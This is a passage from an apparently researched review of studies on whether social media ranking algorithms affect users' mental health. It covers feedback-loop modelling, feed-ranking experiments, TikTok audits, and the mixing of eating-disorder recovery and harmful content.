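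For the second study, Taylor and Choi surveyed 155 students three times in four weeks. Lonelier students later found the algorithms less responsive, but how responsive students found the algorithms did not predict their later loneliness. The study therefore does not show the loop Taylor suggested, in which "loneliness may beget more loneliness" because of how people perceive algorithms. However, a sample of 155 could easily miss a weak effect of perceived responsiveness on loneliness. The students rated their own impressions, so loneliness may have changed how they judged the feed while the posts stayed much the same.

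### A small model of the loop

A simple model can show what a loop would do to someone under lasting stress. The numbers here are invented. Distress and the share of distressing content in the feed are both measured as deviations from the person's baseline, on a standardised scale:

$$\text{next distress} = 0.5 \times \text{distress} + 0.2 \times \text{share} + \text{stressor}$$

$$\text{next share} = 0.8 \times \text{share} + 0.3 \times \text{distress}$$

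The stressor, such as a difficult job, is constant. Half of any distress carries over to the next step, as does 80 percent of any change in the feed. The 0.2 is the feed's effect on distress, and the 0.3 is the effect of distress on the feed. The equations have the same form as the cross-lagged model, with feed content in place of social media use.

If the feed had no effect on distress, the person would settle where distress = 0.5 × distress + stressor, which makes distress twice the stressor. With the loop, the feed stops changing when 0.2 × share equals 0.3 × distress, so the share is 1.5 times the distress. Putting that into the first equation gives:

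$$\text{distress} = 0.5 \times \text{distress} + 0.3 \times \text{distress} + \text{stressor}$$

$$\text{distress} = 5 \times \text{stressor}$$

The loop therefore makes the stressor's lasting effect 2.5 times as large. The table shows a person who is at baseline when a stressor of 1 begins.

| Step | Distress with the loop | Distress if the feed had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
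| 5 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Eventually | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Distress levels off because the loop is weaker than the tendency of both distress and the feed to return to normal. The loop's strength is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. At each step, distress loses 0.5 of its value and the feed's deviation loses 0.2, and the product of those is 0.10. If the loop's strength exceeded 0.10, distress would keep growing until something outside the model stopped it, such as the person deleting the app. Even when distress stabilizes, the feedback can leave a person much worse off.

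The outcome depends heavily on how sensitive a person is to the feed. The loop would multiply the stressor's lasting effect by about 1.4 if the feed's effect on distress were 0.1 instead of 0.2, and by 10 if it were 0.3. Modest differences in sensitivity could therefore leave a few users badly affected and many barely affected.

The loop can also help if distress leads someone to watch comforting videos, as it might for the depressed and anxious students in Russell's account. The 0.3 then becomes −0.3, so the share of distressing content falls as distress rises, and distress settles at 1.25 times the stressor instead of twice. The same software could therefore make stress harder to bear for some users and easier for others.

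The model also shows why yearly panels can miss a loop. If each step were a week, a passing disturbance would shrink by half in about 11 weeks, and only about 3 percent of it would remain after a year. A study with yearly questionnaires would estimate the effect of the feed on distress at about 0.01, even though the true weekly effect was 0.2. Finding no effect after a year would therefore be weak evidence against such a loop. Nagata's team found effects from year to year, which suggests either a slower process, such as a habit that gradually strengthens, or outside troubles that last for months.

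### Measuring the four numbers

Real people will not follow two straight-line equations exactly, but the model shows that researchers would have to measure both distress and feed content frequently, for the same people and at the same intervals.

- The 0.5 is how much distress carries over. Researchers could estimate it from short questionnaires every day or week, using periods when the feed and the person's circumstances change little.
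- The 0.8 is how much of a change in the feed persists. Audit accounts could watch distressing videos for a while and then return to neutral behaviour, so that researchers could record how quickly the feed recovers. How fast TikTok adapts to watch time bears directly on this number.
- The 0.3 is how much distress changes the feed. Researchers could combine the questionnaires with donated records like those Griffiths and colleagues collected in 2024, and check whether distressing content increases after a person feels worse than usual.
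- The 0.2 is how much the feed changes distress. This calls for an experiment, because a bad week can alter both. Researchers could randomly vary the amount of distressing content in people's feeds and record how they feel afterwards.

The 0.3 also needs to be split, because it combines the user's choices with the recommender system's response. Kelly and Sharot's participants chose more negative pages even though they had no ranked feed. If people's own choices accounted for half of the 0.3, the loop would multiply the stressor's lasting effect by about 1.4 without ranking and by 2.5 with it. To separate the two, researchers would need to record what users searched for, watched and skipped, as well as what the platform offered them.

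Studies so far have not tracked both feeds and symptoms over time. Nagata's team measured symptoms repeatedly but not feeds, while Leung's team looked at feeds without following people over time. Georgia Tech's *New Study Could Show How TikTok's Algorithm Affects Youth Mental Health* describes an ongoing project that examines young people's TikTok data. With such data and repeated measures of mood, researchers could estimate how distress changes the feed, but they would still need an experiment to estimate how much the feed changes distress.

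## Does changing the ranking change how people feel?

To find out how much a feed changes someone's mood, researchers have to change the feed themselves. Several teams have randomly assigned users of the same platform to different rankings. Everyone stays on the platform and can still message friends, so any difference in mood between the groups beyond what chance would produce comes from the change in the feed.

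Most of these researchers were studying politics and also asked about mood or well-being. Their results depend a good deal on when they asked.

### Emotions straight after reading

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports an experiment with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet made them feel.

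Tweets from the engagement-based ranking made people angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12, happier by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09. The ranking therefore picked tweets that were more emotional in general. Among political tweets alone, anger rose by 0.37 standard deviations.

The researchers also re-sorted each person's tweets, about twenty in all, by stated preference, meaning whether the person wanted to see tweets like that one. The ten highest-ranked tweets caused less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the ten chosen by engagement. But this result is partly due to the method, because participants rated their emotions and their preferences in the same sitting, and a tweet that infuriated someone would often have received a "no" and dropped down the list. Participants also never used the re-sorted feed.

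Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, measured people's emotions while they were using X. The study followed 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or towards democratic norms. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds. Participants occasionally saw a short survey between two posts, where they rated how strongly they felt a particular emotion from 0 to 100.

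| Emotion | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sad | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Calm or excited | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The effects in the two columns are almost equal in size but opposite in direction, even though the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 percent in one experiment and raised it by only 23 percent in the other. The placement of the surveys probably explains this. They appeared where the extension had just removed a hostile post or right after one it had inserted, so in both experiments the answers largely reflect whether the person had just read a hostile post. The answers are good evidence that these posts make people angry and sad, but they don't show how people felt over a whole session.

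A survey after the experiment showed no significant effect on any emotion. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the effects were short-lived. But the survey covered the emotions people associated with reading social media over the previous week, so it could have detected a week of calmer reading even if each burst of anger passed quickly. Its five answer options, from "never" to "all the time", may have been too coarse to register a difference of a few points out of 100.

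### Ranked and time-ordered feeds over several weeks

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for slower changes. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to stay on either the ranked "For You" feed or the time-ordered "Following" feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. Both feeds are ordinary settings on X, so people could follow the instruction on their phones as well as on a computer.

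Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants had used the ranked feed and 24 percent the time-ordered one, so the researchers could estimate the effects of switching the ranking on and off separately. The table shows these effects on an index of low well-being, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean people felt worse. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published p-values.

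| Change of feed | Effect on low well-being | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered to ranked | 0.033 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| Ranked to time-ordered | 0.010 | −0.03 to 0.05 |

Neither effect is statistically significant. Switching the ranking off is unlikely to have improved well-being by more than about 0.03 standard deviations on average. The estimate for switching it on is less precise because it is based on only about 1,200 people, and it is compatible with a decline of up to 0.10 standard deviations.

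Switching the ranking off may be a poor test of its effects, judging by the political results of the same experiment. People who switched it on moved towards more conservative views on current issues, but people who switched it off did not move away from them. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, whose posts keep appearing in the time-ordered feed afterwards. The same could be true of well-being, since someone who followed dozens of fitness accounts because the ranked feed recommended them will still see their posts after switching it off. Switching the ranking on avoids this problem, but the people who did so had earlier chosen a time-ordered feed over X's default, and may respond differently from other users.

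Guess and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Moving people from a ranked feed to a time-ordered one made them use the platforms less but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The study was about politics and reported no results for mood or well-being. None of the other experiments described here that changed people's feeds included Instagram, which has prompted much of the concern about body image, so they don't show whether its ranking affects how people feel.

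### Five new rankings on three platforms

A time-ordered feed is one alternative to engagement-based ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five others on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. Three came from a competition judged by academics, and the researchers chose the other two. They used data from 9,386 American adults who joined between July and October 2024 and kept a browser extension installed for at least a week. All had reported that at least 30 percent of their social media use was on a computer.

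When a participant opened a feed, the extension intercepted the first batch of posts, usually about 50, and sent the text to the researchers' server. The server applied one of the five rankings and returned a new list. Posts for the 2,729 people in the control group also went through the server but came back in their original order, so these people waited as long for their feeds as the other participants did.

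The researchers measured mental health with the WHO-5, the questionnaire on mood, energy, rest and interest in daily life, using five answer options instead of the usual six. They also asked people whether, on each platform in the past two weeks, they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The table gives the effects of each ranking compared with the platforms' own ranking, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean lower well-being or a worse experience.

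| Ranking | What it did | Well-being (95 percent interval) | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.006 (−0.06 to 0.05) | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | 0.013 (−0.04 to 0.07) | −0.064 |
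| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.013 (−0.07 to 0.04) | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.016 (−0.07 to 0.04) | −0.068 |
| All five together | | −0.003 (−0.04 to 0.03) | −0.038 |

None of the rankings had a detectable effect on well-being. For all five together, the standard error was 0.019, which gives a 95 percent interval of:

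$$-0.003 \pm 1.96 \times 0.019 \approx -0.040 \text{ to } 0.034$$

The result therefore rules out, by the usual standard, an average improvement of more than 0.034 standard deviations or an average decline of more than 0.040. These limits are small. If we assume a standard deviation of 4 points on the five questions' total score, which runs from 0 to 20, a change of 0.04 standard deviations would be equivalent to about one person in six moving one answer by one step.

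The new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations, so they were capable of affecting people. They could have affected well-being just as much without the experiment detecting it, because the experiment estimated the effect on hostility more precisely, with a standard error of 0.012. If the rankings had changed well-being by the same 0.027 standard deviations, the experiment would have had only about a 30 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result.

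The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, a list of outcomes published before the experiment, included the WHO-5 well-being index among its primary measures and invited rankings designed to improve well-being. But the researchers tested five rankings, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to improve knowledge of the news.

User experience became slightly worse, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike posts that contradict their views, and that these rankings may have removed posts people valued. The last explanation doesn't fit well, because Add News removed nothing, and Diverse Approval also replaced political posts but barely changed the experience. The posts that the rankings added are a more likely cause. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization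 without Reducing Engagement* mentions that the lack of a real cycle of user testing for the rankings may be another reason.

The researchers also tried to measure emotions as they happened. Once a week they placed a question in the feed. One asked whether reading the platform that day made people feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". They found no effect, but with only 2,297 answers, the margin of error was about 0.55 either way on a five-option question. An effect as large as the one Piccardi and colleagues found would have been well within that margin.

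The changes also lasted less than the study's six months. Two of the rankings started in early September 2024. The other three started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on 21 October. The first follow-up survey began on 29 October, when some participants had seen a changed Facebook feed for only about a week. The second took place in mid-January. The well-being estimate combines both surveys, and only 53 percent of participants answered at least one.

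### Hiding toxic posts

A related experiment had a very different result. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. They defined toxic content as rude or disrespectful comments that might make someone leave a discussion, and hid anything a classifier predicted at least a third of people would call toxic.

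Hiding a post is similar to ranking it at the bottom of a long feed, since few people scroll far enough to reach it there. The experiment also measured symptoms directly, using the GAD-7 for anxiety and, for depression, the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts.

The main analysis covered 664 people. For some, the extension hid toxic content. For others it hid nothing, or hid a similar amount of content at random. Toxic material fell from 7.75 percent of what people saw to 0.05 percent. The researchers expected that this might help in some ways and hurt in others, and on balance it hurt:

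- Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, with an interval of about 0.05 to 0.25.
- Anxiety scores rose by 0.7 points out of 21, and depression scores by 1.0 point on the PHQ-9's 27-point scale.
- The share of people who scored 10 or more on at least one of the two scales rose by 12.1 percentage points.

Hiding posts at random had no significant effect, so the disruption of losing posts doesn't explain the result. Participants who had toxic posts hidden from them were no more likely than the others to report a change in their social media experience. Six weeks after the main survey, their symptoms were still 0.13 standard deviations higher, though that estimate is less certain because many people had dropped out.

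Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think symptoms increased mainly because of loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Hostile posts often come from friends or from political allies attacking the other side, so hiding them may remove signs that other people are around and care about the same things. In line with this, the increase in symptoms was larger among people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary people close to them, and near zero among people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion is organised by topic.

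This explanation is plausible but has weaker evidence than the main result. The loneliness figure comes from only 171 people, because the researchers added the question partway through the study. When they included later answers from the first group of participants, the estimate fell to 0.21. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to have more friends in their feeds, so those who had more may have differed from the rest in other ways.

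In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the ranking that moved toxic posts down changed well-being by only 0.003 standard deviations. If the two questionnaires measured the same thing, the two results would differ by about 2.7 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. Several things could explain the difference.

- The WHO-5 asks about feeling cheerful and rested, so it could miss a rise in worry or self-criticism, although people with more symptoms usually have lower well-being.
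- Moving a post down is a weaker change than hiding it. The rankings moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50, so people who kept scrolling would still have seen many toxic posts.
- The larger effect may be partly a fluke. It comes from a much smaller sample, and just over half of the 1,394 people who enrolled did not make it into the main analysis, though they left at similar rates from all groups.

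Piccardi and colleagues found that people were less angry and sad just after a stretch of feed without a hostile post. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found more symptoms after six weeks without toxic posts, but no significant change in anger. If both results hold up, a person's immediate reaction to a post is a poor guide to its effect on their symptoms. Until someone repeats the six-week experiment, the safest reading is that removing hostile posts does not clearly help users' mental health and may harm it.

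The result is hard to extend to the posts that worry eating disorder researchers. An argument among friends about an election may remind people that they belong somewhere, but a stranger's video about skipping meals is less likely to.

### Why leaving a platform is a different test

Experiments in which people give up a platform have found small benefits. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite two such experiments by Allcott and other economists. In one, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections reported well-being that was 0.09 standard deviations higher. In the other, people who deactivated it before the 2020 election improved by about 0.06 on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

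Campaigners could easily cite such results as evidence against algorithms, but someone who leaves Facebook gives up much more than its ranking. They also lose messages, groups, birthday reminders, advertisements and arguments, and they gain free time. Suppose that *W* is a person's well-being with a ranked feed, with a time-ordered feed, or off the platform. The effect of leaving then has two parts:

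$$W_{\text{off}} - W_{\text{ranked}} = (W_{\text{off}} - W_{\text{time-ordered}}) + (W_{\text{time-ordered}} - W_{\text{ranked}})$$

A deactivation experiment measures the combined effect of a platform and its ranking, so it can't isolate the effect of curation. If people feel better after deactivating their accounts, the cause could be the ranking or the rest of the platform. The ranking could even have helped them a little while the rest of the platform made them feel worse.

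In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, switching to a time-ordered feed changed well-being by −0.01 standard deviations, with a range of about −0.05 to 0.03. If the switch had the same effect on Facebook, ranking would account for none of the 0.06 benefit of leaving Facebook by the best estimate, and about half of it at the top of the range. The comparison is rough because the platforms, years and questions differed.

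Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges as Facebook reached them between 2004 and 2006, and estimated that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook did not launch its News Feed until September 2006, so for most of that period there was no feed to rank. Braghieri and colleagues proposed that students felt worse because they compared themselves unfavourably with others, and students could do that by looking through one another's profiles.

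### How much the null results rule out

The experiments by Stray and Gauthier and their colleagues make it unlikely that the rankings they tested have a large average effect on the well-being of adults who use Facebook, X or Reddit. The experiments are much weaker evidence about teenagers on TikTok or people with eating disorders on Instagram.

One reason is how little of people's social media use the rankings changed. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of about 8.5 minutes a day actively using the three platforms on a computer. About half of them put their total social media use, including phones and other apps, at more than 90 minutes a day. For someone who spent 90 minutes, the new ranking would have reached less than a tenth of the total. If effects grow in proportion to the time affected, the upper limit of 0.034 standard deviations would become:

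$$0.034 \times \frac{90}{8.5} \approx 0.36$$

If a ranking improved well-being by 0.36 standard deviations when applied to everything a person saw, its effect would be larger than the 0.25 reduction in depressive symptoms that May and colleagues found when people cut down on social media. The true figure is probably much smaller. People tend to misjudge their own use, and nobody knows whether effects grow in proportion to time. But the calculation shows that a large change to someone's feeds could have a wide range of effects, even if the interval for a small change is narrow and around zero. This is less of a problem for Gauthier and colleagues' experiment because it could include phones, though it still changed only one of the apps that people used.

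The participants were also unlike the groups of most concern. They were all adults, with an average age of about 50 in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment and about 41 in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues'. Most of the evidence on harmful feeds comes from teenagers and young women, and mainly from TikTok and Instagram, where pictures and videos matter more than text. Stray and colleagues' rankings scored posts by their words, including captions and written descriptions of images, and left photos and videos with no text where they were.

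The rankings would have done little about harmful health content even on those platforms. A calm, friendly video about eating 900 calories a day contains no insults or outrage, so a ranking that moved toxic posts down wouldn't affect it. A ranking that favoured compassion and personal stories might move it up. The experiments tested whether less divisive political content improves well-being, and politics probably has only a small effect on most people's well-being.

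It is less certain that the experiments included too few people with serious symptoms. Nearly 31 percent of Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' participants scored 10 or more on at least one of the two symptom scales before the experiment began. Hiding toxic posts raised symptoms by 0.22 standard deviations in the quarter of participants who started with the most symptoms and by 0.05 in the quarter who started with the fewest. People with more symptoms may be more sensitive to the change, but the sample was too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

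Stray and colleagues had a large enough sample to look for such differences, but they broke down their well-being results by party, race and gender, not by how people felt at the start. Their average could therefore hide benefits and harms that cancel out, or a large benefit to a few people.

Finally, each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, people who make videos for a living would soon notice what was reaching an audience and make more of it. A ranking that stopped promoting videos about extreme diets might then lead people to make fewer of them, which no browser extension can do.

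## Can harmful and supportive content be separated?

The experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit mostly moved or hid political posts. For mental health content, the obvious ranking to try would keep posts that help people and drop those that hurt them. This would work only if help and harm come from different posts and software can tell them apart.

### Thirty new accounts on TikTok

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Pooriya Jamie and two colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested how TikTok responds to people who want help. They ran 30 new accounts in the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for expressions of distress ("I feel depressed and lonely" and "why do I feel so lonely and empty?"), and the other half searched for "depression help" and "mental health advice". Each account watched seven videos after each search, for 10 to 15 seconds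 each, and did not search again that week.

Software then scrolled through 40 videos a day in each account's "For You" feed. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged from a screenshot whether each video was about mental health, and the account followed one of three habits:

- Engaged accounts watched mental health videos for about half a minute and left everything else after about seven seconds.
- Avoidant accounts did the opposite.
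- Passive accounts gave every video six to eight seconds.

No account liked or followed anything, so TikTok had little besides watch time on which to base its recommendations. Five accounts used each combination of search and habit, and together the 30 accounts collected 8,727 videos.

The researchers also had the model label videos as potentially supportive (such as professional advice and crisis resources) or potentially harmful (those that might normalise dangerous behaviour, spread misinformation or make distress worse). The table shows the average share of all the videos an account saw that received each label.

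| Habit | First-day search | Mental health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

How much mental health content an account received depended mainly on what it watched. All the accounts received similar amounts on the first day. For accounts that engaged with this content, the amount rose for several days and then levelled off. For the others, it dropped sharply on the second day.

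The searches had more influence on the mix of harmful and supportive videos. Engaged accounts that had searched for help received about a third fewer potentially harmful videos than engaged accounts whose searches had expressed distress. They also received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, but some of the harmful videos were about suicide and self-harm. The most common harmful kinds were milder: misleading symptom checklists and "toxic positivity", which means telling people with a real illness to cheer up.

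How much searching for help reduced the harm is unclear, because the paper also gives figures that show no reduction. It reports that 41.9 percent of "For You" recommendations were harmful for engaged accounts that expressed distress, and 42.9 percent for those that sought help. The 42.9 percent figure can't describe the same videos as the table, since recommendations made up about 95 percent of everything the accounts saw. If 42.9 percent of them had been harmful, the overall harmful share for the help-seeking group would be at least 40 percent, not 17.8.

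The labels are also unreliable. The researchers compared the model's labels for 100 videos with a person's, using the F1 score, which falls when the model flags the wrong videos or misses the right ones. The model scored 77 percent for identifying mental health videos, but only about 64 percent each for harmful and supportive ones.

These errors matter most for the avoidant accounts. The model flagged about 25 percent of all videos as being about mental health, but only 63 percent of the flagged videos in the check really were. It therefore wrongly flagged about 9 percent of all videos:

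$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.63) \approx 0.09$$

That is about 11 percent of the videos unrelated to mental health. At that error rate, a feed with no mental health content would score about 11 percent, close to what the avoidant accounts scored.

Jamie and colleagues conclude that avoiding mental health videos doesn't fully remove them from the feed, and that a single search has a lasting effect. Both conclusions may be true, but classification errors could explain most of the mental health videos that remained. The audit also had no accounts that never searched, so it doesn't measure how much mental health content any new user would see. But the gap between 45 percent and 12 percent is much too large to be the result of classification errors.

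The audit only partly tested whether TikTok can recognise that someone wants help, because its accounts made just two searches on one day, compared with a week of watching. A real person looking for help might search repeatedly, save useful videos and follow a therapist, and TikTok might respond to that. The audit also used new accounts, so it provides little evidence about what happens after years of use.

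### Why recovery videos bring diet videos with them

A recommender system can mix helpful and harmful videos even when its predictions are accurate. Many systems represent each video as a list of numbers, so that videos with similar subjects or audiences have similar numbers. A video about recovering from anorexia and one that glamorises it may share hashtags, pictures of food and many viewers.

A recommendation system can link two videos simply because the same people watch both. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 of every 1,000 people who finish a certain recovery video also finish a certain weight-loss diary, compared with 20 of every 1,000 viewers in general. Someone who finishes the recovery video would then be 15 times as likely as the average viewer to finish the diary. A system that predicts what people will watch is therefore likely to recommend the diary, regardless of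 whether it would set back that person's recovery.

Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026), in *Blurring the Boundaries*, call this connection "algorithmic linkage". They cite a 2024 test by Golbeck in which Pinterest recommended material that reinforced eating disorders after users viewed posts about recovery. The link can also work in the other direction. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* describes selecting a pro-thinness slogan on Pinterest and getting suggestions that mixed the warning signs of anorexia with posts urging readers not to eat.

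In June 2025, Griffiths and colleagues collected the top 25 TikTok results for each of ten popular eating disorder recovery hashtags. Of the 250 posts, 58.4 percent had themes that supported recovery, such as challenging guilt about food, and 50 percent had themes that reinforced eating disorders, such as calorie counts or romantic portrayals of starvation. Some posts had both. So a platform that recommended only posts with recovery hashtags would still recommend a good deal of harmful material.

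They then examined a month of TikTok data from 42 people with diagnosed eating disorders, most of them young women with anorexia, this time classifying videos by hashtag. The participants received an average of 139 recovery videos and 39 pro-eating disorder videos, out of about 5,900 in total. A few people received far more than the rest, and half of the participants received 13 or fewer pro-eating disorder videos, at most about one every two days. Unlike the ratios from the 2024 comparison of TikTok feeds, these counts show how often people encounter these videos.

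Participants who received more recovery videos also received more pro-eating disorder videos. The correlation was 0.91, or 0.81 after the researchers accounted for how many videos each person received overall. About a quarter of the videos identified had both kinds of hashtag, but the researchers excluded these from the main analysis, so they don't explain the correlation.

The correlation alone can't show that recovery videos lead to harmful ones, because someone preoccupied with food may seek out both. The researchers didn't check which came first in anyone's feed. As they suggest, a better test would use new accounts that watch only recovery videos.

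They also found no link between either kind of video and the severity of participants' symptoms. With 42 people, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.41 or more, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit from recovery videos or modest harm from the others.

Recovery videos may expose people to more harmful content than videos with openly pro-eating disorder hashtags do. If half of the recovery videos in people's feeds had harmful elements, as half of the popular ones did, the average participant would have received about 70 such videos in the month, compared with 39 videos with openly pro-eating disorder hashtags.

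The people Parnell and colleagues interviewed separated helpful from unhelpful content differently than the hashtags did. The one kind of video they described as helpful showed people with eating disorders living full lives outside the illness. They found it unhelpful to see food diaries, before-and-after pictures of weight gain in recovery, and gym videos from accounts that were supposedly about recovery.

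Even sincere recovery videos can lead viewers to compare themselves with others. One of these interviewees saw people recovering faster, felt she wasn't working hard enough, and ended up looking at accounts she called "awful". A participant in *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, a study of content moderation, also described competition over "who can recover the fastest".

### The same post at a different time

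Researchers at Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne asked 31 UK adults with current or past eating disorders how algorithms shaped what they saw. According to Loughborough University, some participants valued affirmations that gave them "that little boost", and saved messages or images to look at in difficult moments. Others felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with material about eating disorders. Saukko, who led the research, writes in *How social media draws vulnerable users back to eating disorder content* that supportive and potentially harmful posts often appeared side by side in one scrolling session. Saukko also says that participants' accounts do not show that the posts caused their setbacks.

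The university published this research in 2026, but the interviews seem to be older. Loughborough University's *New animation aims to help people with eating disorders* describes 31 interviews that the same research group conducted during the pandemic, before September 2021. TikTok and Instagram have changed a lot since then. Saukko (2023) also summarises the interviews in *Mental Health and the Libertarian Structures of Social Media Platforms*, adding that people felt better using messaging apps with friends they trusted, and that recovery influencers could repeat the triggering style of diet influencers' imagery.

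In *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues (2026) describe more directly how a post's effect depends on the viewer. They used the same 27 interviews with teenagers as in their study of algorithmic recommendation. They sorted the posts into seven types, including entertainment, body image, mental health and AI-generated content, and found that participants saw both benefits and risks in every type.

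One participant found self-harm content validating at 13 but in retrospect thought it had been harmful. It kept appearing years later, which the participant found triggering. An 18-year-old enjoyed a trend, set to a Taylor Swift song, in which people showed tattoos over their self-harm scars. She kept interacting with the videos until people began posting fresh wounds. Both kinds of video belonged to the same trend, so a system that relied on the song or hashtag would have had trouble separating them.

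The problem extends beyond mental health content. A transgender 18-year-old who had been the only trans pupil in a school of a thousand found reassurance in videos about gay and trans people. But other people posted homophobic videos under the same hashtags, so those reached him too.

These are memories, some of events several years earlier, and people may judge their younger selves by what they have learned since. But surveys also suggest that a viewer's emotional state matters. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 52.8 percent of respondents said the effect of seeing or sharing self-harm content depended on their emotions at the time. Another 34.9 percent said it worsened their mood, and 1.5 percent said it improved their mood. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?*, 63.3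 percent of people who had seen such content said it worsened their mood, and 3.2 percent said it improved their mood. The reported answers in the Australian survey didn't include "it depends", which may explain some of the difference between the two surveys.

The effect of self-harm content varies, but it rarely improves people's mood. It may still help in other ways, such as making people feel less alone, which a question about mood might not capture.

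A viewer's changing mood also affects what the recommender system learns. A 17-year-old told Winstone and colleagues that she was more likely to interact with self-harm and eating disorder videos when she felt worse, because they were easier to relate to. Suppose a teenager feels low on three evenings out of ten, and watches 20 videos about hating yourself on each of those evenings and two on each of the others. The low evenings then account for 60 of the 74 videos, or about four-fifths of the evidence of her interest in them, though they make up less than a third of her evenings. The system may still offer her such videos on a good evening.

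### Distress and company in a news feed

A feed can both help and harm its users even without personalised ranking. In *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News*, Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a news feed on Bluesky, a Twitter-like platform that opened to the public in February 2024. The feed collects headlines from established news organisations and shows the newest first.

The researchers compared Bluesky users who had engaged with the news feed to users of other feeds who had never engaged with it. To make the groups more alike, they matched people on 520 measures of how much they had posted and what they had written over at least 30 days beforehand. This left about 165,000 users.

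After news users first engaged with the feed, their posts scored 51 percent higher for expressions of depression than those of the comparison group. Scores were 36 percent higher for anxiety, 28 percent for stress and 16 percent for suicidal thoughts. But expressions of loneliness were 41 percent lower, and news users posted about two comments a day, compared with 0.28 in the comparison group.

News users' higher depression scores and lower loneliness scores may reflect a change of subject more than a change of mood. The scores come from software that looks for words and phrases typical of Reddit forums such as r/depression and r/lonely. Someone who writes about a war or layoffs may use some of the same language as someone who is depressed. People who post about loneliness probably write mostly about themselves, whereas news users used "I" and "me" slightly less than the comparison group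 and words such as "they" 91 percent more.

The depression score looks especially doubtful because each additional bookmark of the news feed was associated with higher depression scores, but also with fewer angry words and more positive ones.

The definition of exposure causes another problem. Pal and colleagues counted people as exposed if they had bookmarked the feed, or had liked, reposted, quoted or commented on its posts. A person who read the headlines every day without clicking would not count as a news user. Commenting on the news also made someone a news user, so it is less surprising that news users commented more. The matching can't correct for this, or for a sudden event such as losing a job.

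The feed is in time order and the same for everyone, so the study doesn't show what personalised ranking does. At most, it suggests that distressing subjects can also give people something to talk about together. Stronger evidence of this kind comes from Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who found that hiding toxic posts made people lonelier.

### What removing posts costs

Removing posts is the simplest way for a platform to separate harmful content from the rest. In 2019 several companies, including the owner of Instagram, tightened their rules on self-harm and began to remove or blur more images and to add warnings and links to help. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports on a 2022 survey about these changes. Nearly all the respondents had a history of self-harm, and about 39 percent had kept a separate account for mental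 health or recovery.

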